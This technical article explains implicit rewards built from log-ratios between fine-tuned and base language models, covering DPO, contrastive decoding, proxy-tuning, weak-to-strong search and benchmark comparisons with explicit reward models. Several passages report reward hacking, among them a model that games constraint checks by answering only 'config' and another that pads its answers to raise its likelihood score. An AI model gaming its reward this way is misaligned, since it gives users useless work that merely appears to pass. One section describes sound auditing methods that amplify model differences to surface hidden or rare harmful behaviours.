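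### What the subtraction removes

Anything that multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor in both models cancels out of the log-ratio. In the phone-menu example, GPT-2 gives the repetitive continuation a log-probability of −23 and the sensible one −86. If fine-tuning GPT-2 as an assistant changed these to −24 and −80, each model alone would still rank the repetition far ahead. But the log-ratios would be −1 for the repetition and +6 for the sensible continuation, so the sensible one would get the higher reward. The repetition would score lower because it was already easy to predict and fine-tuning didn't make it easier.

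Common words should cancel in the same way. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the tokens that reward models score highest with those that language models consider most probable. The lists based on log-probabilities were messier, and words such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of them. But if "The" has a probability of 0.3 as the first word of an answer under both the base model and the fine-tuned model, its log-ratio is zero.

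The log-ratio exaggerates the importance of changes in very rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a token that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 0.69. Yet only the second change noticeably affects what the model writes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports this problem when scoring single tokens by the difference between two models' log-probabilities, and weights the log-ratios to bring out the tokens that gained or lost the most probability.

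With that exception, there is a good case for subtracting the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's. Fluency, grammar and word frequency account for much of a text's log-probability, and their effects are largely the same in both models, so subtraction removes most of them.

### What the subtraction leaves in

What remains after the subtraction is everything that fine-tuning changed. Developers hope that this is mostly quality, but fine-tuning also teaches habits.

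Take a prompt with three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third answer is the best. The demonstrators write the second one 60% of the time, purely out of habit, and each of the others 20% of the time. A fine-tuned model that copies them perfectly gives these log-ratios:

| Answer | Reference probability | Fine-tuned probability | Log-ratio | Utility |
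|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 2 |

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities helps somewhat here. The reference model makes A the most likely answer and the fine-tuned model ties A with C, but the log-ratio ranks C above A. It still ranks B first, however. If the demonstrators had chosen B because it was the best answer, both columns of probabilities would be the same as they are now. No calculation on those probabilities can distinguish the two situations, so the information about utility has to come from another source.

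*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) discusses the stock names in stories written by language models, such as Elara in those by Google's Gemma models. The paper cites a definition of "slop" as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human writing. Suppose a base model uses the name Elara about as often as people do, and its fine-tuned version uses it a hundred times as often in the same contexts. The name's first appearance then adds 4.6 to a story's log-ratio, whether or not the story is good. That is nearly as much as the whole answer "It is Paris" received in the earlier example.

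The strength of such habits depends on the training. The same paper cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on demonstrations preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on demonstrations can leave a model's outputs less or more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. So we can't assume that every log-ratio rewards the same clichés.

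Log-probability differences can also look like a reward when no one intended them to measure quality. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases* examines the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, a model from a different company. Some such reward exists for any two models, so it exists here even though no one trained Gemma towards Llama. The log-probabilities of the two families differ in how they favour words for agency (roughly, achievement and control) and words for communion (roughly, warmth and fellowship). Reward models built on the two families differ in the same way.

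### The log-ratio at the optimum

A reasonable defence of the log-ratio is that the model in the habit example imitates demonstrators, while the derivation of the implicit reward assumes a model that maximizes a reward under a KL penalty. At the exact optimum of that training, β times the log-ratio equals the training reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, so a habit can have a high log-ratio only if the training reward favours it.

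*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) shows that when many answers are sampled from the optimal model, their average log-probability under that model is close to a fixed value, the negative of the model's entropy. This average also equals the average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β, minus a constant. A large collection of answers with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the reference model.

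Tan and colleagues measured how reward relates to likelihood under the reference model, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF and its original reward and reference models. Across individual answers, reward and likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.38. Across large collections of answers, resampled from outputs generated with 25 sampling settings, average reward and average likelihood had a correlation of −0.93. Because the sign of the correlation depends on whether one compares answers or collections, likelihood under the reference model does not reliably predict reward. This supports subtracting it when the aim is to recover the reward.

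But Tan and colleagues measure quality by the reward model's score, and recovering that score is useful only if it tracks utility. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines where reward models' preferences differ from people's. It alters one feature of an answer, for example by adding redundant phrases, while trying to keep the rest the same, and then compares which version the models and people prefer. The results suggest that ordinary RLHF can magnify small quirks in the preference data.

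Preference data can also bring back the very thing that the subtraction was meant to remove. Citing earlier work, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* notes that annotators tend to favour answers that base models find likely, even when the answers being compared are equally correct. A perfect estimate of the annotators' preferences would preserve this bias, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. In symbols, suppose that

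reward = utility + a × log ref(y),

where a measures how much annotators like familiar text. The log-ratio at the optimum then contains the reference model's log-probability again, multiplied by a/β. With a at 1, answer A in the table gets 0.92 more points than C for being familiar. If C were better than A by only half a point of utility, the log-ratio would rank A first, even after perfect training.

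Replacing human annotators with language models may not avoid this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that language models judging writing prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that this explains their apparent preference for their own text.

The other weakness in the defence, which applies to reinforcement learning but not to DPO, is that training doesn't reach the optimum. A model can come close to the highest possible score and still rank uncommon answers wrongly, as the earlier three-answer example showed. Developers also have good reason to stop early, because training hard on a flawed reward leads to over-optimization. The closer training gets to the optimum, the more closely the log-ratio matches the reward, including the reward's mistakes.

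### A bonus for likelihood alone

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that rewards likelihood directly. Its prompts combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A model trained only to pass the checks can neglect the request. One such model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered only "config".

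Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints is proportional to

P(constraints met | answer, request) × P(answer | request).

The program checks the first factor and ignores the second. An obvious repair is to add a bonus for the second, so they tried

reward = share of constraints met + 0.1 × e^(average log-probability per token),

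with the bonus only for answers that met at least one constraint. A frozen copy of the original model computed the log-probabilities from the request alone.

This bonus rewards high likelihood under the reference model, whereas a log-ratio would subtract that likelihood.

For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality | Average log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
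|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Checks plus bonus within a band | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, the model learned to raise likelihood by writing long, repetitive answers. The share of unique two-token sequences in its output fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7% after. The answers averaged 1,677 tokens, with a limit of 2,048.

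Training on the checks alone lowered quality from 3.98 to 2.16, with very short answers, so the bonus can't be blamed for the whole drop to 1.91. With the bonus, the model still neglected the request, but in a different way, and the bonus's own effect is clearest in the length and repetition of the answers. This evidence comes from a single ablation on one small model.

The result is more striking because the bonus is so small. At the average log-probabilities in the table, it is about 0.02 before training and 0.05 after, compared with 1 for meeting every constraint. The training method, GRPO, may explain why such a small bonus had an effect. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and usually divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all the answers meet the same constraints, only the likelihood bonus distinguishes them, and the division makes a small difference affect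 training as much as a large one would.

The last row of the table shows the method that Yoon and colleagues recommend. Before training, they have the original model answer each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and compute the likelihood of both answers given the request alone. An answer whose likelihood falls between these two values gets a fixed bonus. One that is more likely than the unconstrained answer gets no reward, even if it meets every constraint. Without this upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and the average length rose to 780 tokens. Likelihood was a useful sign that an answer still addressed the request, as long as training did not keep rewarding higher likelihood. This fits with the turning point that Zhang and colleagues found in people's ratings.

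### The likelihood of a known correct answer

Likelihood works much better as a reward when somebody has already decided which text should be likely. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, train models on questions that come with a reference answer. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is

log P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

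Reasoning is rewarded only for making the reference answer more probable, so fluent, repetitive reasoning gets no reward just for being likely. A person or some other trusted source supplies the reference answer, and that answer ties the reward to usefulness.

Without the logarithm, the reward is the probability of producing the reference answer exactly, which is the expected utility under the all-or-nothing function that Eikema and Aziz criticized. That reward is reasonable for a short numerical answer but unusable for a 200-token proof. If better reasoning raises each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.85, the proof's probability rises from about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, a difference too small for training to use. The log-probability rises from −44.6 to −32.5, which is easy to detect.

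Experiments support this. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-probability rewards worked at least as well as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On long answers that no program could check, rewards based on the plain probability failed to improve the model, while log-probability rewards matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. They matched it because the model's reasoning shrank early in training and stayed very short, so the procedure had mostly turned into ordinary fine-tuning.

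A reference answer is still only one way to word an answer. A correct answer in different words gets credit only to the extent that the reasoning behind it also makes the reference wording likely. If the reference answer is wrong, training on this reward pushes the model toward the same mistake.

Piao and Park (2026) use the same kind of reward in *GeneralThinker* and report similar results. Qwen2.5 models trained with it had an average accuracy of 31.5% on mathematics and science, the same as models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. They did better on general questions, scoring 36.4% compared with 34.6%.

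Piao and Park then add a log-ratio for each token of the reasoning. This is the token's log-probability under the model in training, which sees the question and the correct answer, minus its log-probability under the reference model, which sees only the question. A token scores highly if knowing the answer makes it more likely, so the log-ratio contains information about utility that it would lack if neither model saw the answer. It can also pick up other differences between the two models, and they found that it could destabilize training unless they limited its size. They therefore use it only to shift credit among the tokens of a response, while the likelihood of the correct answer determines whether training encourages or discourages the response as a whole. With these limits, average accuracy rose to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general questions.

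## Ranking answers and steering generation with the log-ratio

A log-ratio can change what a model writes without changing its weights. It can be used to adjust the probability of each token during generation, or to choose the highest-scoring of several answers the model has written. Most of the experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

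### Contrastive decoding and its cutoff

The same subtraction works on any two models that share a set of tokens, even if neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the log-probabilities of a small model, called the amateur, from those of a large model, called the expert. One pair was OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, and OPT-13B, with 13 billion. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so the subtraction should penalize text with those faults.

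On its own, the difference favours odd tokens. In one example, the best next token is the year "1961", but "NetMessage", which makes no sense there, has the highest difference of any token, 10.6. The expert gives "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the amateur gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The difference also underrates obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is close to zero and bad continuations score higher.

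Li and colleagues therefore consider a token only if

expert's probability for the token ≥ α × expert's highest probability for any token,

with α set to 0.1. Here is how the cutoff works in the first example. The probabilities are invented, except those for "NetMessage".

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Difference | Passes the cutoff of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | Yes |
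| Honolulu | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.56 | Yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | +2.30 | Yes |
| Washington | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.69 | No |
| NetMessage | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | +10.6 | No |

"1961" now wins. After "unic", the cutoff is about 0.099 and only "orn" passes, so its low score doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, and used beam search to find 256-token continuations with a high total difference. Crowdworkers compared these with continuations from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. They preferred the contrastive decoding continuations 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

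When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff and searched for a high difference without restriction, GPT-2 XL produced gibberish. The text contained practically none of the repeated phrases that a search for high likelihood leads to, but its perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text, rose from about 18 to 200,000.

They also scored existing texts with both measures. Likelihood alone ranked repetitive text above human text, with average log-probabilities of −0.79 and −3.20 per token. The difference between the two models ranked the human text higher, at 0.62 per token compared with 0.21 for the repetitive text.

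This evidence is about a large model minus a small one, and it may not hold for a fine-tuned model minus its base. The subtraction helps when the second model has the faults one wants to remove. Li and colleagues found that it hurt in summarization, where they subtracted a small model that had been fine-tuned to summarize. That model's most likely summaries were already good, so the subtraction penalized good summaries. Some of the text a base model makes likely is also good, so subtracting the base could cause the same problem.

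### Shifting a large model with a small pair

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use the log-ratio to imitate the fine-tuning of a model that nobody has fine-tuned. Emulated fine-tuning takes the log-ratio from a small pair of models and applies it to a larger base model:

log P(token) = log large base(token) + [ log small tuned(token) − log small base(token) ] − log Z.

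Z makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one. Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time because Z can't be computed for whole answers. This is an approximation because it ignores whether a token leads to high or low log-ratios later in the answer.

Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place but doesn't know which one. The large base model has the right city, but might give his year of birth instead. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

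| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Log-ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | 0.01 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | +0.90 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | +0.90 | 0.20 |

The log-ratio rules out the year, which isn't the kind of answer the user wanted, but gives both cities the same score. "Paris", the correct answer, wins because the large base model assigns it a higher probability.

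Mitchell and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the answers. On average, a large base model steered by the log-ratio of a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Its gains in helpfulness were smaller. The reverse combination, a small base model steered by the log-ratio of a large pair, improved helpfulness more than accuracy.

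The factual judgements are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Mitchell and colleagues also worried about extreme ratios on rare tokens. They tried a filter that leaves the small tuned model's probability unadjusted for tokens outside its most likely set. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions raised them to about 0.35. This formula has less need of a cutoff than contrastive decoding because it still includes the large model's probability. A log-ratio of 10.6 multiplies a token's probability by about 40,000, but a one-in-a-billion token is still very unlikely after that increase.

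Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and call it proxy-tuning. They add and subtract logits instead of log-probabilities, but at each position the two differ only by a constant, which Z absorbs. They steered the base version of Llama 2 70B with the log-ratio between the 7B chat and base models. The scores are percentages, and lower is better for toxic output.

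| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic output | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, informative and true | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. That average includes a result of over 100% on the last test and only 53% on arithmetic. The 7B chat model does well on its own, so the difference between the second and third columns is a better measure of the 70B model's contribution. In programming, the 70B model added almost nothing. Proxy-tuning it with a 7B model fine-tuned on code solved 70.7% of the problems on one benchmark and 50.6%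 on another, while the 7B code model alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%.

The words that proxy-tuning promoted most show that much of a log-ratio is style. On misleading questions, they included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", and phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". These phrases may suit such questions, but they reflect the chat model's style as much as its knowledge.

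Liu and colleagues also multiplied the log-ratio by a strength α between 0.2 and 2. As α increased, more of the answers to misleading questions were true. The share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. A higher α strengthens everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including caution that was already sufficient.

### Amplifying rare behaviour

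Exaggerating the effects of fine-tuning is useful for someone who wants to know what those effects are. A harmful response that occurs once in 100,000 answers will rarely appear in a test of a few thousand. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes making such responses more common by going beyond the fine-tuned model:

log P(token) = log tuned(token) + α × [ log tuned(token) − log base(token) ] − log Z.

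Suppose fine-tuning raises the odds of a harmful token against a harmless one from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds by another factor of 100, so setting α to 1 raises them to 1 in 100. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to look for hidden behaviour. Reversing the sign steers a model away from a behaviour. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) does this by subtracting the logits of a model fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

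Amplification shows that a failure is possible, but the amplified model's failure rate isn't the original model's. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide a way to get from one to the other. Their main case is a failure that fine-tuning was meant to suppress, so they amplify in the opposite direction:

log P(token) = log base(token) + α × d(token) − log Z, where d(token) = log base(token) − log tuned(token).

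An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and higher values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. In the running example, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. An attempt fails if the model writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts with either the base or the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures. With α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

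They then estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α. For each failed answer, they subtract the average d of the possible tokens at each position from the d of the actual token, then add up the differences. The average of these sums over the failed answers equals the slope of the failure rate's logarithm. This uses probabilities the two models have already computed, so it requires no further attempts. If the slope were 2, lowering α by 5.5, from 4.5 to its value for the fine-tuned model, would multiply the failure rate by e^(−11), from 12% to about 2 in a million.

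This extrapolation assumes that the slope stays about the same throughout the extrapolated range. To choose α, they measure how far the amplified model has moved from the base model at different values, which doesn't require labelling failures. They also compute a second estimate by reweighting the failed answers. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled attempts, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

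Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, and some tokens may still be too rare to appear before that happens. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids generation by running the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, recording the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raises most at each position, and counting which ones recur. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes and about comments in computer code, a clustering method found one group of tokens about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. These words belong in a record of what fine-tuning changed, but they would be a nuisance if someone used the log-ratio to score answers.

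### Choosing among sampled answers

A log-ratio can also select complete answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same prompt, another pair of models computes each answer's log-ratio, and the answer with the highest score wins. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, extend this to partial answers, so that a small pair can guide a large model as it writes. Their algorithm works as follows:

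1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of each, L tokens long.
3. Score all W × K partial answers by their log-ratio under the small pair, and keep the best W.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then return the one with the highest log-ratio.

With W = 1, K = N and no limit on L, this is best-of-N selection. The small pair only scores the text, so it can use a different tokenizer from the large model, and the method doesn't need the large model's probabilities.

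As with single tokens, a partial answer's log-ratio reflects how much its expected value has changed since the start. But this is the expected value when the small tuned model finishes the answer, and here the large model finishes it.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with DPO, then used it to steer larger models. On summarization, their search scored higher than best-of-N selection and emulated fine-tuning. On writing positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning with a carefully chosen strength did better than the search when the models used the same tokens.

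They then used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own. The guiding pair was Zephyr-7B, a model trained with DPO, and the checkpoint that training started from. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. Best-of-N used 16 answers for the 7B and 8B models and 4 for the rest, to match the number of continuations in the search.

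| Large model | Unaided | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 |

Zephyr-7B alone had a win rate of 13.2%, so its log-ratio helped to choose among answers from much better models. Best-of-N achieved much of the gain, but it was less reliable with another pair, Tulu 2 before and after DPO. There, best-of-N lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 22.4%, while the search raised it to 26.0%. Beam search for the large models' own most likely answers gave no consistent improvement, which is further evidence that the log-ratio contributes something that likelihood doesn't.

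### Why sampling protects the signal

Best-of-N selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. An answer must appear among the N samples to be selected, and if the model gives it with probability p, the chance that it appears is at most N × p. In the contrastive decoding example, "NetMessage" would have less than one chance in 20 million of appearing among 16 next-token samples from the expert. A search over all tokens always finds it because it has the highest log-ratio.

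Sampling seldom produces very rare text, for which the log-ratio is least reliable. A search over all text compares so many candidates that the highest score is likely to come from an error in the log-ratio.

Weak-to-strong search lies between the two. If it keeps one partial answer and samples 16 continuations per round, each round can multiply an answer's probability by up to 16, and ten rounds can multiply it by up to about a trillion. Zhou and colleagues warn that more continuations and shorter chunks steer the model more strongly but can lead to over-optimization.

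Sampling ensures only that the candidates are plausible under the model that generated them. An ordinary answer from Llama 3 70B may be unlikely under both of the small models that score it. Plausible answers also vary in style and length, so selection can still favour a style or length that fine-tuning made more likely.

Zhou and colleagues' win rates are only weak evidence about answer length. With Zephyr's guidance, Llama 3 70B's win rate rose by 6.3 points before adjustment for length and 3.5 after, which would make sense if the search chose longer answers. For GPT-3.5, however, the unadjusted rate rose by only 2.0 points and the adjusted rate by 4.1. Their results tables don't include the length of the answers or how repetitive they are. The published work on these methods appears to lack a direct measurement of either for answers selected by a fine-tuned model's log-ratio to its base.

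## Accuracy compared with explicit reward models

A log-ratio can help a model choose better answers and still be less accurate than an explicit reward model. Researchers measure accuracy by counting how often each method scores the preferred answer higher in pairs that were not used to train either one. Explicit reward models have usually been more accurate, but the margin depends heavily on the test, and in the best-controlled experiments the log-ratio is more accurate in some comparisons.

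### Ranking accuracy

The standard measure is ranking accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × pairs tied) / all pairs.

A reward ranks a pair of answers correctly if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and random guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as the 2.99 by which "Paris" scored above "Lyon".

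How good an accuracy is depends on the labels. An accuracy of 70% is about the best one could hope for on judgements like those of the InstructGPT labelers, who often disagreed, but it is mediocre if only one answer in each pair solves a mathematics problem.

Accuracy also depends on how closely the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Test data from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution, and a change of source is called a distribution shift. Shifts matter because a reward model usually scores answers from a model that is still being trained.

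### Early comparisons

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, their first results suggested that DPO models might generalize to unfamiliar data about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning, but they said the question needed more study. Those results also concerned the answers the models wrote, and a model can write good answers even if its log-ratio ranks other models' answers badly.

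Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models directly with the implicit rewards from DPO. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B both ways. Each training run used one of three preference datasets, and they measured accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

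The implicit reward and the explicit model did equally well on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments, but its advantage was fairly small. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average under distribution shift, and by 7% at most.

They also tested new prompts and new answers separately. In one test, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then had to rank summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model in both tests.

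A gap of a few points can matter when a reward is used for further training. Lin and colleagues tested iterative DPO, in which a model writes new answers, a reward labels the better and worse ones, and DPO trains the model on those labels. Gemma 2B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 5.9% before DPO and 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

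The explicit models in this study made one pass over the data, while DPO made two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. Lin and colleagues chose these settings by a search on the Gemma models, which is reasonable, but some of the difference in accuracy could still come from the settings.

RewardBench is a benchmark by Nathan Lambert and colleagues with comparisons in chat, reasoning and safety. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites it among earlier evidence that implicit rewards tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit reward models do. Benchmarks like this mostly score models that developers have already released, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gap comes from the type of reward.

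### Published models on RMGAP

The same difficulty affects a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests whether a reward model detects what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same basic question, written in clearly different styles. Language models then wrote a separate request to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise definition to use in legal documents, and another is for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. Each request also comes in two paraphrased versions.

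Zhou and Li report two measures of accuracy. Pairwise accuracy compares the answer that suits the request with each of the other three separately. Best-of-N accuracy counts only cases where that answer scores higher than all three, so guessing gets 25%. The figures below are percentages averaged over four domains.

| Model | What it uses as the score | Pairwise | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit reward | 70.0 | 49.2 |
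| Tülu 3 8B reward model | Explicit reward | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit reward | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Log-probability of "YES" when asked if the answer is good | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Log-probability of the answer, early tokens weighted most | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Log-ratio | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Log-ratio | 54.5 | 29.9 |

The Tülu log-ratio is 14.6 points behind the best 8B explicit model, Skywork's, on the pairwise measure and 18.1 points behind on the stricter one. But the two models differ in many ways. Skywork's developers built theirs on Qwen3 and trained it on carefully selected comparisons only to score answers. Tülu 3 8B DPO is a chat assistant built on Llama 3.1 and trained to write answers.

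The Tülu reward model is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model as the DPO version. It leads by 7.3 points on the pairwise measure and 8.2 on the other, so the gap shrinks by about half. Zhou and Li used existing models, and differences in training data or settings could account for some of the remaining gap. Explicit reward models can also fail, as RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing.

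Zephyr's log-ratio helped *Weak-to-Strong Search* choose better answers from much larger models. It may be good at recognizing generally helpful answers but bad at recognizing which of four decent answers suits a particular request. RMGAP tests only the second ability. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the answers to each question differ mainly in style.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities may contribute to the low scores, because it removes that model's existing ability to match an answer to a request. Suppose a request asks for a terse definition. The reference model gives a terse answer a log-probability of −60 and a chatty one −90, and DPO changes these to −58 and −87. Either model alone would rank the terse answer far ahead, but the log-ratios are +2 for the terse answer and +3 for the chatty one, so the chatty answer gets the higher reward.

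The single-model log-probability in the table, which subtracts nothing, was more accurate than both log-ratios. It is the endogenous reward from *Generalist Reward Models*, computed with a discount that puts half of the weight on roughly the first ten tokens. It comes from a Qwen model, and the log-ratios come from a different model family, so the comparison doesn't show whether subtraction made the log-ratios less accurate. The same Qwen model was even more accurate when prompted for a verdict.

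The log-ratios were stable even when they were wrong. The two DPO models ranked all four answers in the same order for all three versions of a request 59% and 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. This stability is only limited reassurance, because a score that did not depend on the request would be perfectly stable.

Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users' preferences might produce a different ranking of the models. The answers also vary a lot in length, which affects a log-ratio summed over tokens.

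### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared the two kinds of reward on nine agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions and sees the result of each. The tasks included shopping on a simulated website, doing household chores in a text-based simulation, and using software tools. Llama 3 8B Instruct made five attempts at every task, and a reward model picked one. The reward models were trained on only three of the nine tasks. The table also includes results on those three tasks when a fine-tuned version of Llama made the attempts. Each score is the percentage of a task completed or the percentage of tasks completed, depending on the task.

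| Tasks | One attempt, likeliest tokens | Implicit reward, best of 5 | Explicit reward, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, original model | 52.7 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Shopping, fine-tuned model | 61.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Household chores, fine-tuned model | 71.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Science experiments, fine-tuned model | 66.6 | 70.6 | 76.1 |

Across the nine tasks, selecting from five attempts with the implicit reward scored 2.0 points higher than a single attempt, while selecting with the explicit reward scored 8.8 points higher. On three of the tasks, the implicit reward's selections scored lower than the single attempt. The five attempts were randomly sampled and may have been worse on average than the single attempt, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the implicit reward ranked them poorly.

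Xia and colleagues trained the two rewards on very different signals. For the explicit model, they explored many sequences of actions, estimated how well the agent would end up doing from each point, and trained the model to predict those estimates. For the implicit reward, they sampled 16 complete attempts at each task and fitted the log-ratio to the final score. The explicit model was therefore trained on much more detailed information about which actions led to success, so the experiment compares two complete methods of building a reward, including their training signals.

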